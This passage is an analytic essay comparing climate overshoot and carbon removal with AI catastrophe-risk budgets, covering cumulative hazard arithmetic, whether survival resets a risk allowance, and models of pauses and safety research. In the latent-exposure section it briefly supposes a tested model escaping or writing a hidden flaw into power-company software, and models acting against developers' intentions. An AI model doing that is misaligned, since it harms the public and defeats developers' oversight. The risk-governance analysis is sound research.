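Markusson and colleagues want anyone who writes about removal to state its limits and to say how far emissions must fall, when and in which sectors. Edwards and colleagues begin the summary of their 2026 assessment by saying that the world needs both removal and emission cuts, but they also make clear that cuts must contribute the most. This largely meets Markusson and colleagues' request.

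### Estimates of the extra warming

Markusson and colleagues write that deterrence of emission cuts could be causing warming to overshoot the 1.5°C limit by 0.3–1.5°C. They take the range from two papers that measured different things, and neither estimated how much delay has occurred.

The lower figure comes from Grant and colleagues. In one of their scenarios, planners in each decade cut emissions slowly because they expect large-scale removal in the next, and each time it fails to arrive. Emissions exceed the budget by more than 400 billion tonnes, and warming exceeds the 1.75°C goal by about 0.3°C. Grant and colleagues also modelled a 2°C goal but left out 1.5°C because it is so difficult to reach without any removal. The 0.3°C is therefore an excess over a higher limit than 1.5°C.

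They also modelled the opposite case, in which governments cut emissions without counting on removal and removal then succeeds. If governments keep cutting just as fast, removal takes another 825 billion tonnes out of the air by 2100. The table gives the approximate warming in 2100 for each combination.

| Strategy in the 2020s | If removal succeeds | If removal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions without relying on removal | 1.2°C | 1.75°C |
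| Cut more slowly and rely on removal | 1.75°C | 2.05°C |

The outcome in the first row depends on what governments do after removal succeeds. If they ease emission cuts instead, fossil fuel use could stay level for 40 years and warming would still end at 1.75°C. The additional removal raises the century's costs by about 20 percent compared with cutting emissions without removal. All the pathways start from cuts in the 2020s that mostly have not happened, so the temperatures are out of date, but the order of the outcomes does not depend on them.

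The upper figure comes from a 2020 calculation by a Lancaster University research project, intended as a plausible worst case. It combines three sources of extra carbon dioxide.

The first is removal that replaces cuts and then fails. Scenarios for 1.5°C expected roughly 260 to 1,200 billion tonnes of removal this century, and the calculation assumes that 70 percent of it replaces cuts that would otherwise have happened. If none of the removal happens, 180 to 840 billion tonnes stay in the air.

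Side effects add another 90 to 490 billion tonnes. Companies can inject captured carbon dioxide into old oil fields to force out more oil, and burning that oil usually releases more carbon dioxide than the field stores. Farmers may also clear forests or drain peat to make room for energy crops.

The largest part is "imagined offsets", where emitters put off expensive cuts in the hope that someone will remove the carbon later. Volunteers who plant trees, the owner of the land and a company that buys credits for the trees might all treat the same carbon as permission to emit. Treating all cuts that cost more than $100 a tonne as at risk, after subtracting the remaining budget and the planned removal, gives between 670 and 1,090 billion tonnes.

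The total is 1,360 to 2,000 billion tonnes. This range is narrower than the sum of the three ranges because the more removal people plan, the fewer expensive cuts they have left to postpone. The extra emissions would add 0.6–0.9°C at the central estimate of the climate's response and up to 1.4°C with a strong response, which is slightly below Markusson and colleagues' figure.

This is an upper bound on the danger. It assumes that removal fails completely for 70 or 80 years while people go on believing in it, and that emitters abandon every expensive cut. It also leaves out ways removal could help, such as cheaper carbon capture for factories. Its author argues that complete failure is possible, citing nuclear fusion, which has remained decades away despite decades of research. Nobody has attached a probability to the scenario, so the range of 0.3–1.5°C is not a forecast.

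### Experiments on public attitudes

Experiments can test whether hearing about removal makes people less willing to cut emissions. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal*, gave 984 US adults information about different forms of removal. Learning about some of them indirectly lowered support for policies to cut emissions, by making climate change seem less threatening.

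Sol Hart, one of the researchers on the 2017 study, and colleagues later ran two more experiments in the United States and found smaller effects. CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*, a summary from a University of Michigan policy centre, describes the effects as very small or absent, depending on the design. Hart concluded that people who communicate about climate change should not worry much about mentioning removal.

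Merk and Wagner tested behaviour as well as opinion. They showed messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and observed whether they supported a large US environmental charity. Some researchers expect news of carbon removal, or of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, to make people complacent, while others expect it to alarm people into doing more. Merk and Wagner found little or no sign of either effect. Baiman (2022), writing on a carbon removal mailing list, quoted a paper that reported a similar result from two experiments, in which players invested the same amount in cutting emissions in every condition.

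Specialists are more worried than these results suggest. *Carbon removal experts* (Hiar, 2024) describes a large survey in which researchers who study removal said it could discourage emission cuts. They know the industry and its politics well, but the survey recorded their expectations, not actual delays.

Lenzi makes the main objection to being reassured by the experiments, which is that the public does not set emission targets, so polls are little help in predicting whether a minister would use removal to justify a weaker one. The experiments are good evidence that a single message about removal hardly changes public opinion, but none of them tested governments or companies. The prospect of removal could still cause large delays in emission cuts through scenarios and net targets, because this does not require voters to change their minds.

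### The dispute over UNEP's overshoot report

The argument about messages returned when UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot*. The climate research organisation Climate Analytics published *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) the same day. It praised UNEP's account of the dangers, but found only one passing reference to phasing out fossil fuels and no mention of the effort to move away from them that more than 50 countries had begun at the previous year's UN climate summit.

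Bill Hare, chief executive of Climate Analytics, said the UNEP report described the problem well but did a poor job of showing how to solve it. Climate Analytics thought UNEP had sidelined research on how many sectors could eliminate their emissions by mid-century. According to that research, governments acting with the greatest possible ambition could halt warming by then and bring it well below 1.5°C by 2100.

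Others objected to the reliance on removal itself. UNEP considers newer removal methods necessary, but outside scientists interviewed by Fortune (2026) called them unreliable and expensive. A campaigner quoted by Common Dreams said that delay is a decision, not a neutral act.

UNEP had tried to prevent this reading. IIASA's summary presents removal as "in addition to, not instead of" cuts, and treats a return to 1.5°C as credible only if warming peaks well below 2°C and leftover emissions fall. By the standard of Markusson and colleagues, that phrase is too vague without quantities. UNEP supplied them in October in its Emissions Gap Report, which set out the cuts needed by 2030 and 2035. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, because Climate Analytics' preferred course also has temperatures falling after mid-century, which would almost certainly take some net removal. The criticism about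 fossil fuels is harder to answer, because a government reading a report on overshoot needs to know which fuels it must stop burning at least as much as how to cool the planet afterwards.

### Who bears a failed bet

Betting on carbon removal might be unfair even if it succeeds. Lenzi reports an argument by the philosopher Henry Shue that the bet mainly benefits existing polluters and wealthy people alive today, who pay slightly less for emission cuts, while the risk falls on the global poor, who could not possibly consent to it. Large-scale removal could also compete with food production for land and water, so some poor people might suffer whether or not it worked.

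Lenzi thinks one can resist this argument. The 1.5°C goal requires removal, and meeting it would spare poor countries some of the worst effects of warming. A "wise" overshoot, in which short-term emissions help developing countries end extreme poverty, is at least conceivable. He concludes that removal can be a valuable way to limit dangerous warming or an unjust gamble against the future, depending largely on how many emission cuts people postpone. He also sees hubris in scenarios that treat warming as neatly reversible.

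Bourban separates two questions of justice, one of which is whether people suffer avoidable harm. An overshoot would cause such harm directly, and it may also leave later generations to choose between dangerous warming and large-scale removal with harmful side effects. Bourban counts being forced to make this choice as a harm in itself, because people who had no part in creating the problem would have to wrong someone.

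Cutting emissions now places most of the cost on people alive today, while overshooting passes much of it to later generations, along with the risk that removal will fail. Bourban cites modelling in which limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot reduces global output by 0.5–4.8 percent compared with overshooting. The economy recovers the cost in the second half of the century, even before counting the climate damage avoided. The people who bear the cost are therefore not the ones who benefit, which gives each generation a reason to pass the problem on.

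Bourban argues that governments have a duty to avoid overshoot or keep it as small as possible. He accepts that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and overshoot of 1.5°C can no longer be avoided, but governments can still keep it small. The strength of his case depends on the claim that deep cuts, which would still reduce the peak, remain feasible without large-scale removal, through renewable energy, changes in diet and travel, and lower birth rates that people choose freely.

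### Separate targets and removal obligations

The most common proposal is to set one target for emission cuts and another for removal. In the earlier example, the country would promise to cut its emissions to 40 million tonnes and, separately, to remove 20 million. If the removal failed, the promised cuts would still stand, and anyone could see which promise the government had broken. Markusson and colleagues support this, as does Bourban, who wants countries to apply it in their pledges under the Paris Agreement. Bourban also wants them to keep removal small, because the temptation to substitute it for cuts grows with its scale.

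Separating removal from emission cuts costs more because a government can no longer choose whichever is cheaper. The 20 percent extra in Grant and colleagues' model gives some idea of how much more. Separation also leaves open which emissions count as unavoidable. Markusson and colleagues would include only those from essential activities that are hard to clean up. Leaving the choice to the market would let whoever could afford removal keep emitting, and would use up removal capacity that the world needs for net-negative emissions later.

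Separate targets make broken promises visible but do not force anyone to keep them. In 2021, Johannes Bednar and colleagues proposed carbon removal obligations, which would make emitters liable for removing the tonnes they emit beyond the budget. A company that emitted an excess tonne in 2030 would owe a tonne of removal and pay interest until it delivered. If removal cost $200 and the interest rate were 3 percent, the company would pay $6 a year, or $180 over 30 years, on top of the cost of removal. The interest would charge companies for the time their carbon dioxide stays in the air and help cover the risk that they go bankrupt before removing it.

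Bednar and colleagues found that charging emitters interest on their carbon debt led to much deeper near-term emission cuts, and to removal that started earlier and grew more gradually. Discounting makes removal in the distant future look cheap, and interest offsets this effect. Without interest, an emitter that expects to remove the carbon later has an incentive to exceed its budget now. An AI developer that expected to restore its risk allowance later would have the same incentive to exceed it.

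An obligation to remove one tonne for each tonne emitted would still not compensate people harmed during the overshoot, or cover the possibility that the climate warms more than expected. *Fair carbon removal obligations under climate response uncertainty* estimates how much "preventive" removal the world would need to prepare for that extra warming. When the emissions happen, nobody knows how much extra removal will be needed, so governments would have to decide in advance who is responsible for it.

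## Why a probability already run cannot be removed

A company that owes a tonne of carbon removal can meet that obligation by taking a tonne out of the air. An AI developer that has run too much risk has no equivalent remedy, because probabilities of catastrophe accumulate differently from tonnes of carbon.

### A sum and a product

Cumulative emissions are a sum. If E₁, E₂ and so on are each year's net emissions, the total is

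C = E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + …

Cumulative emissions fall in any year when net emissions are negative. Yearly emissions of 40 billion tonnes, then 30 billion, then minus 20 billion add up to 50 billion tonnes.

The chance of coming through the same years without a catastrophe is a product:

S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Here p₁ is the probability of catastrophe in the first year, p₂ the probability in the second year given that the first passed safely, and so on. Because each probability already assumes survival up to that point, multiplying the factors 1 − p₁, 1 − p₂ and so on gives the exact probability of survival, S, even if the same underlying danger runs through every year. No probability is below zero, so no factor is above one. Another year can therefore never raise S, and the total probability of catastrophe, 1 − S, never falls.

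Suppose the AI programme with a 10 percent allowance for its whole life runs a 6 percent risk in each of its first two years. Its chance of surviving both is 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.8836, so its total risk is 11.6 percent. A third year at 6 percent would raise the total to 16.9 percent, and one at 1 percent would raise it to 12.5 percent. A perfectly safe third year would leave it at 11.6 percent. To get back to 10 percent, the programme would need a 101.9 percent chance of surviving the third year, which is impossible. It could have stayed within its allowance by limiting the second year's risk to about 4.3 percent, but it lost that option when the second year ended.

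Cumulative hazard looks more like carbon, because it adds up. The programme has accumulated 0.124 against an allowance of 0.105. Carbon dioxide can flow out of the air, but a hazard can't be negative, so the cumulative total can never fall.

The philosopher Toby Ord drew the same conclusion about humanity as a whole in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his call for "a strict risk budget over our entire future", which he describes as a "non-renewable resource". At a steady risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average and would use up a 10 percent allowance in less than 11 centuries. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent to 0.81 percent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.46 percent. A fixed allowance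 can therefore last forever if each period uses less of it than the one before. The post adds that a constant risk can also be acceptable if it is tiny and the future is finite. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 percent over a trillion years.

### The argument that survival resets the budget

*Risk Contracts* proposed tradeable permits to endanger the world. It was posted on 30 September 2016 under the name SquirrelInHell, according to the forum index alongside MrMind's *Open thread, Oct. 03* (2016). One commenter thought that a budget of this kind misdescribes danger.

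The commenter based the claim that "the budget replenishes" for a survivor on the example of a Friday drive to the cinema, which carries perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of death. On Thursday that risk is real, but by Saturday the person is home and the trip has turned out to be harmless.

The same is true in the revolver example. The player has a one in six chance of dying in each round, but a player who survives still has their whole future. If one round was worth playing, the next might be too, yet a player who sets out to play seven rounds has only a 28 percent chance of surviving them all.

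Using cumulative hazard corrects the error in simple subtraction, which treats seven rounds of Russian roulette as worse than certain death. But the objection remains, because the budget still shrinks after rounds that did no harm.

SquirrelInHell argued that a risk still counts against the budget after the holder survives it. The holder must subtract the share of possible futures, weighted by probability, that their actions have "spoiled". In the running case, the first year spoils 6 percent of the futures open at the start. The second spoils 6 percent of the remaining 94 percent, or 5.64 percent of the original futures, for a total of 11.64 percent. Survivors live in an unspoiled future, but that does not reduce the share that was spoiled.

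SquirrelInHell measured how likely the programme was, judged from the start, to end in catastrophe. After two years that figure is 11.6 percent. The commenter instead measured how much danger lies ahead for someone who has survived so far, which depends only on what happens next.

### Why past risk should not change the next choice

The commenter is right about any single decision. Suppose the programme's managers are deciding at the start of the third year whether to stop or continue. If stopping is worth A to people who have reached that point, and continuing is worth B on average, then from the beginning the options are worth 0.8836 × A and 0.8836 × B. Both are multiplied by the same number, so the risk already run cannot change which is larger. Stopping would not lower the 11.6 percent either. If the third year carried a tiny risk and would produce a cure for a major disease, refusing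 to continue only because the first two years were reckless would give up the cure without making those years any less reckless.

Economists have a version of this principle, that a choice should not depend on history or on events that can no longer happen. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer call it separability and set out to test it experimentally in *Are bygones bygones?* (2005). They describe it as standard in decision theory but open to question. In *Dynamic preference foundations of expected exponentially-discounted utility*, Webb (2023) calls a related condition "foregone-risk independence" in a model of choices about risk and time.

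Some theorists think past risk can matter to a reasonable person. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, values a gamble by averaging its outcomes according to their probabilities. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defended people whose preferences do not fit this theory. On this view, a risk that someone has already borne is gone, but it can still affect what they want next, as a meal they have eaten can. Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than choose between them. After the toss, the losing child points out that the mother preferred tossing a coin to choosing, and asks her to toss again. The mother can reasonably refuse, because the child has already had a chance.

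*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends the same freedom. It answers the usual argument against people like the mother, which is that some sequences of choices leave them worse off by their own standards. If someone cares about risks as well as outcomes, their standards already include the risks, so the argument doesn't show that their behaviour is irrational.

This permits a manager to care about the total risk run but does not require it. A manager who considers only future risk is not making a mistake, so holding a programme to its original allowance needs a separate justification.

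### What happens when every survivor gets a reset

Resetting the allowance as a rule, instead of once, lets the risk accumulate. Suppose a regulator gives each developer a 10 percent allowance for the risk of catastrophe, lets the developer use all of it, and grants a fresh one whenever no catastrophe has occurred. Over ten cycles, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. With more cycles, it approaches 100 percent.

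*Risk Contracts* contains a rule that avoids this for an endless chain of AIs, each building the next. Each AI gives its successor a fixed fraction of its own budget, so the budgets shrink at every step, much like Ord's shrinking risk per century. The table compares the full reset with a shrinking series that starts at 5 percent and halves each time.

| Cycles completed | Total risk with a fresh 10 percent each time | Total risk with 5 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on |
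|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 41% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 88% | 9.7% |

The shrinking series requires much more safety work. SquirrelInHell assumed that each extra unit of work cuts the danger of a new AI by a constant factor, such as a half. If every budget is half the previous one, the first successor might need one unit, the second two and the tenth ten, for a total of 55. With a constant budget, ten successors would need only ten units. A developer that can choose its own rule therefore has a strong commercial reason to prefer the reset.

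### The planner and the survivor

If 100 separate AI programmes all follow the reset rule, about ten end in catastrophe in the first cycle, nine in the second and eight in the third. After ten cycles about 35 are left. At every reset, the managers of the remaining programmes can truthfully report that nothing has gone wrong in their own programme and that the next cycle carries only a 10 percent risk. Their reports leave out the programmes that ended in catastrophe, about 65 by the tenth cycle, which are the evidence against the rule.

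A planner who chooses the rule before the first cycle has to count all 100 cases. A survivor deciding after the fifth cycle counts only the 59 that remain and has no reason to consider the other 41, so the two disagree despite having the same facts. Governments have a similar conflict over ransoms. Once kidnappers hold a hostage, paying may be the best choice left, but a government known to pay will face more kidnappings.

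The planner has the advantage of acting before anything has been lost. If a regulator announces in advance that survivors will receive a new allowance, developers can plan to use up the old one because they expect another. This effect lies entirely in the future, so the survivor's principle that bygones are bygones cannot justify ignoring it.

A manager who has survived to the start of the third year can also apply the forward-looking view to the rule for the remaining years. If the manager grants one new 10 percent allowance for all of those years, the danger ahead is 10 percent, and the total judged from the start becomes 20.5 percent. But if the allowance renews after every cycle, the danger over ten more cycles is 65 percent. A survivor who cares only about the future should reject that as firmly as a planner who counts the past would. An argument for starting afresh once therefore doesn't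 justify starting afresh after every success.

### Weighing costs and benefits instead

The commenter went further and suggested dropping the budget altogether. On this view, a person should take a risk whenever its benefits outweigh its costs, and only then. A budget would add nothing to this calculation and could distort it.

A simple example shows what this view gets right. Suppose the future is worth 100 units, and each cycle of AI development adds 20 units but carries a 10 percent chance of destroying everything. One cycle has an expected value of 0.9 × 120, or 108, so it is worth running. Running four or five cycles gives an expected value of 118.1, and running six gives 116.9, so a planner would stop after four or five.

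A survivor reaches the same decision as the planner. After four cycles the future is worth 180 units, and running one more has an expected value of 0.9 × 200, which is also 180. The survivor stops without any budget because they have gained more and so have more to lose. Surviving does not give them a fresh start in this calculation, but the risk they have already run is not what stops them either. The planner and survivor agree because both are maximising the same average, and neither has promised to stay under a cap.

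The plan still carries a 34 percent chance of catastrophe after four cycles, more than three times the 10 percent allowance. Someone who thinks no programme should impose that much risk on people who have not agreed to it will not think the average settles the matter.

SquirrelInHell's main reply was about coordination. If a thousand people each think a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world is reasonable for a huge personal gain, and all of them act on it, the world has only a 37 percent chance of surviving. The same problem arises with a single developer that keeps the gains while everyone shares the losses. Suppose the developer in the example counts each 20-unit gain in full but only a tenth of what a catastrophe would destroy. It would keep going for 85 cycles, by which time catastrophe is almost certain. An allowance set by someone else limits the damage such a developer can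 do without requiring it to care about the rest of the world.

The commenter's best question was where the allowance comes from. SquirrelInHell had suggested a budget of one in a quadrillion for each person alive in 2016, or about seven in a million in total, and admitted that the choice was arbitrary. The commenter pointed out that somebody has to choose the first number, presumably by weighing costs and benefits. That seems right, and it suggests that a public authority can do this weighing when it sets the allowance, and developers then have to stay within it.

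The authority can also weigh them again later. If it concludes in the third year that another 5 percent risk is worth running, it can permit that, but it would be raising the limit to 16.1 percent, not recovering the programme's original 10 percent.

Both approaches depend on estimates that may be badly wrong. Another reader on the forum warned that when people price risk with a particular model, they take less of the risk it covers and often more of the risk it leaves out. A developer that carefully tracks one kind of catastrophe could likewise take more risk of other kinds, whether it uses a budget or a cost-benefit test.

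### Resolved, latent and future exposure

The cinema trip and the revolver both make the reset argument look stronger than it is for AI, because their dangers end quickly. By Saturday the drive is over, and pulling the trigger on an empty chamber has no further effect. These are cases of resolved exposure, where the catastrophe did not happen and can no longer happen from that cause.

Some past actions can still cause harm. Suppose a developer tests a dangerous model on an isolated computer and then deletes it. If nothing escaped, the exposure is resolved. If thieves copied the model during the test, or if the model wrote a hidden flaw into software that power companies now use, the exposure is latent, and its outcome may remain open for years. The developer may not know whether its exposure is resolved or latent, because a theft may leave no trace. Future exposure is the danger from actions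 the developer has not yet taken, such as training a stronger model.

In the running case so far, each year's 6 percent risk plays out within the year. Suppose instead that the regulator counts the whole danger that a year's work creates, and that a third of the cumulative hazard is latent, meaning it has yet to play out. After two years without a catastrophe, the programme would still face a 4 percent chance of one even if it shut down completely. A fresh 10 percent allowance for new work would raise the danger ahead to 13.6 percent. Even a regulator who accepted the commenter's view and forgave all the risk already resolved would have to count the latent part against the new allowance, leaving 6.2 percent for new work.

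Latent exposure is the only part of a past charge that later work can reduce. If the developer recovers the stolen copy or repairs the flaw, those causes can no longer produce a catastrophe. Removing all the latent exposure would lower the total charge from 11.6 percent to 7.9 percent, back inside the allowance. This is consistent with the rule about products, because the regulator had charged in advance for danger that would have appeared in later years, and the developer made those years safer. The resolved two thirds of the hazard stay on the account whatever the developer does.

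Survival could also lead the regulator to conclude that the danger was smaller than it had thought. It would then lower its estimate of the risk for the past two years, just as the remaining carbon budget can change without anyone removing carbon, but the risk the programme actually ran would be unchanged.

### The climate counterpart of a risk already run

Carbon dioxide in the air produces danger for as long as it stays there. Its closest counterpart in AI is the set of dangerous systems in operation, along with any copies or flaws they have left behind. People can reduce both the carbon dioxide and its AI counterpart, but the danger that has already arisen from them should be treated separately. The comparison therefore goes wrong if it pairs each tonne emitted with a unit of risk run, and each tonne removed with a unit of safety gained.

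| Climate | AI programme |
|---|---|
| Excess carbon dioxide in the air | Dangerous systems in use, with any stolen copies or hidden flaws |
| Yearly chance of crossing a tipping point while above the limit | Hazard |
| Chance of a crossing already run during the overshoot | Cumulative hazard already run |
| A collapse that may have begun but that nobody has detected | Latent exposure |
| Carbon removal | Making systems safer or shutting them down |

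In the earlier overshoot example, warming passes 1.5°C in about 2030, peaks at 1.8°C in 2050, and returns to 1.5°C in 2116 if people remove a net 10 billion tonnes a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each year above the limit carries a 0.1 percent chance of crossing a tipping point that cooling cannot reverse. The chance over the whole overshoot is then 8.2 percent. Doubling the rate of removal would end the overshoot in 2083 and reduce the chance to 5.2 percent.

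The 20 years before the peak account for 2 percentage points of either total. Faster removal after 2050 shortens the remaining period of danger, as a safer AI system would, but does not reduce those 2 points. In 2116 cumulative emissions would be back within the budget, but the world would have run the full 8.2 percent risk by then.

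## What later safety gains can change

Safety work lowers the danger in the months that follow it. Its value to a developer that has already used most of its risk allowance depends on how much danger still lies ahead and whether the developer can still act on the source of that danger.

### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan writes the hazard at any moment as

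hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the company's best model. It runs from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. F′ is how much F rises per month, and S is the safety knowledge the company has built up.

The term h(F) is state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of that capability in operation. The longer people use the model, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. The term k(F) × F′ is step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It accrues with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The EA Forum page *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since one is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than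 by 2029. Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk", according to Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).

Slowing down increases the total state hazard but does not by itself change the step hazard. Suppose that moving to a new model carries a step hazard of 0.02, and that the models used during the move carry a state hazard of 0.003 a month. If the company learns nothing from the extra time, taking four months instead of two raises the move's contribution to cumulative hazard from 0.026 to 0.032.

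Safety knowledge, S, multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so the hazard is at its full size when S is 0 and halves with each additional 0.693 of S. Gan treats S as a stock because a method for finding flaws in today's model should also help with next year's.

New knowledge lowers only later hazard, because each month's hazard depends on what the company knew that month. If a company with S = 0 runs a hazard of 0.01 in January and then learns enough to halve it, February adds 0.005. No later discovery can remove January's 0.01 from the total, for the reasons given in the previous section. A discovery is therefore worth more when more hazard lies ahead. One that cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent prevents 0.115 if the remaining hazard is 1.386, but less than 0.002 if it is 0.022.

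### The cost of pausing late

Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's guess, offered "for the sake of example", of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months at full speed, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan also assumes that half of the hazard is state hazard and that three quarters of it falls in the last three months. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with lower median estimates, of 5 to 10 percent.

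The scenario also includes a 12-month pause at the start, which brings the total risk to 40 percent. This figure is an input too, because Gan assumed that the pause would achieve what the AI Futures Project guessed regulation could. Gan then calculated that safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard per month to reach it. During the pause, the company's weak early model keeps running and adds only 0.018 of cumulative hazard. A year of research multiplies the hazard after the pause by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The total cumulative hazard is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

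A later pause is worth less. The table shows what Gan's formulas give for the same 12-month pause at other dates, assuming the company afterwards follows the path it would have taken anyway.

| Pause begins | Hazard run before it | Hazard added during it | Hazard left after it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.018 | 0.493 | 40% |
| Month 6 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.478 | 43% |
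| Month 12 | 0.158 | 0.132 | 0.437 | 52% |
| Month 15 | 0.338 | 0.384 | 0.373 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 0.726 | 1.367 | 0.235 | 90% |

From about month 16, pausing is worse than not pausing, because the company runs a very dangerous model for a year and little future risk remains for its new knowledge to reduce. Switching the model off would be better, but it cannot undo the risk already taken. By month 15 that risk is 29 percent, and even a perfect safety discovery that day would not lower it.

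Gan is concerned with the monthly ceiling on hazard, not the total, and writes that "a late pause cannot repair a violation that occurs before it begins". A pause works only if the hazard stayed under the ceiling until the pause, the model in use is under the ceiling when the pause starts, and the company learns enough to keep every later model under it without falling more than 12 months behind schedule. In one version, safety research triples in productivity as models improve, while half of the early knowledge goes out of date. With a ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 work. The company learns too little from earlier pauses, and it has already broken the ceiling before later ones. With Gan's main ceiling of 0.0492, no starting date works.

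A cap on total risk reveals the problem sooner than a monthly ceiling does. On the full-speed path, the programme with a 10 percent lifetime allowance uses it up soon after month 10. The hazard doesn't pass the monthly ceiling of 0.0492 until month 13.1, when the total risk has already reached 18 percent. A regulator who watched only the monthly ceiling would see no violation for about three months after the allowance ran out.

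A serious argument for waiting is that stronger models may make safety research more productive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He finds that, for people already alive, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), favours moving quickly to artificial general intelligence in many cases and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

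Gan tested when to start a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive but early knowledge keeps its value, it is still best to pause at the start. If half of the early knowledge is lost but productivity stays the same, the best date is month 2.1, and the improvement is negligible. If both happen, the best date is month 9.2, and the total risk is 27 percent instead of 30. By then, however, the programme has already run a risk of about 8 percent, so that date is a poor choice if it has promised to stay within a 10 percent allowance.

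### Safety work before the danger

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same hazard equation to study when a company should do its safety research and who should give up computing power for it. In the baseline, the company devotes half of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The additional safety work uses computing power taken from customers, so capability research keeps its half and every new model arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months.

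If the company spreads that sacrifice evenly, it can raise safety research to almost 15 percent of its computing power, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it does most of the work early, the risk falls to 51 percent with the same total sacrifice by customers. Safety research then starts with more than a third of the computing power and falls back to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale. Doing the work early helps because safety knowledge gained early reduces risk over more of the path, and because taking computing power from customers hurts them less while the models are weak. When Gan instead started from a 25 percent risk at full speed, early safety work lowered it to 14 percent.

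The first paper's best plan for keeping both the ceiling and the 12-month deadline is what Gan calls "learn-then-replay". For a year the company puts all its computing power into safety research and trains no stronger model. It then follows the full-speed development path, exactly a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the company needs only an eighth of it to repeat development that would originally have taken half. Nearly all the rest can go to safety. Customers receive nothing until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services.

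The risk depends on how productive safety research proves. If the company learns as much from each month of work as Gan's scenario assumes, the plan leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's 8 percent figure applies at 0.69 of that productivity, which Gan calls the plan's "productivity bound" because it is the lowest level that still keeps the monthly hazard under the ceiling. Either result would fit within a 10 percent allowance without any restoration, because the company has done the work before the danger arrives. The calculation assumes that danger ends when AI passes the top human experts and that early knowledge fully protects later models. If half of that knowledge were lost, the plan would need productivity slightly above the assumed level to keep the hazard under the ceiling.

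### If safety research disappoints

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Suppose a company adopts learn-then-replay hoping to keep the risk to 2 percent, but the research is half as productive as the scenario assumes. Under Gan's formulas, the risk is then a little over 20 percent, twice the running case's allowance. The company would discover its mistake only after running part of that risk, and it might never discover it.

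If safety work is only half as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. To meet the ceiling, the company has to halve the final model's hazard almost six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power on safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. At half that productivity, it takes more than 34 months. Gan shows that no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline if productivity is below 0.57 of the assumed level, and leaves open whether one can between 0.57 and 0.69.

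A regulator might respond by extending the deadline and keeping the ceiling, but this can increase the total risk. Gan simulated a controller that slows development whenever the hazard reaches the ceiling. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the controller delays development by 25 months and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 82 percent. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the delay is 52 months and the chance rises to 95 percent. The total risk rises because the hazard, though lower each month, lasts for many more months. In these simulations, Gan adjusted the underlying dangers so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk. If the dangers stay fixed, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent.

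In Gan's simulations, when safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to a small constant share of computing power raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. An early pause can still lower the risk slightly, since the company returns with more computing power and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A pause after about month 13 raises the risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues more generally that standing still is not safe if a risky technology already exists. Faster development can then lower risk by bringing solutions sooner.

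A developer that asks for credit because it expects its safety research to succeed is relying on gains that may never arrive, much as a government does when it counts on future carbon removal.

### Stretching the remaining allowance

Suppose the programme with the 10 percent allowance has already run an 8 percent risk (an illustrative figure, unrelated to Gan's 8 percent). It has used 0.083 of its 0.105 of cumulative hazard, leaving 0.022. That would last 2.2 months at a hazard of 0.01 a month, or 8.8 months if safety work cut the hazard to a quarter of that rate.

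| Monthly hazard | Time until the allowance runs out | Total risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.2 months | 10% |
| 0.005 | 4.4 months | 10% |
| 0.0025 | 8.8 months | 10% |
| 0.001 | 22 months | 10% |

Later safety gains make the programme's risk allowance of 0.022 last longer, and the programme may do a great deal of good in the extra time, but they do not increase the allowance. They correspond to emission cuts, which make a carbon budget last longer without enlarging it. A programme that has already passed its limit has no allowance left to extend, however much safer it becomes.

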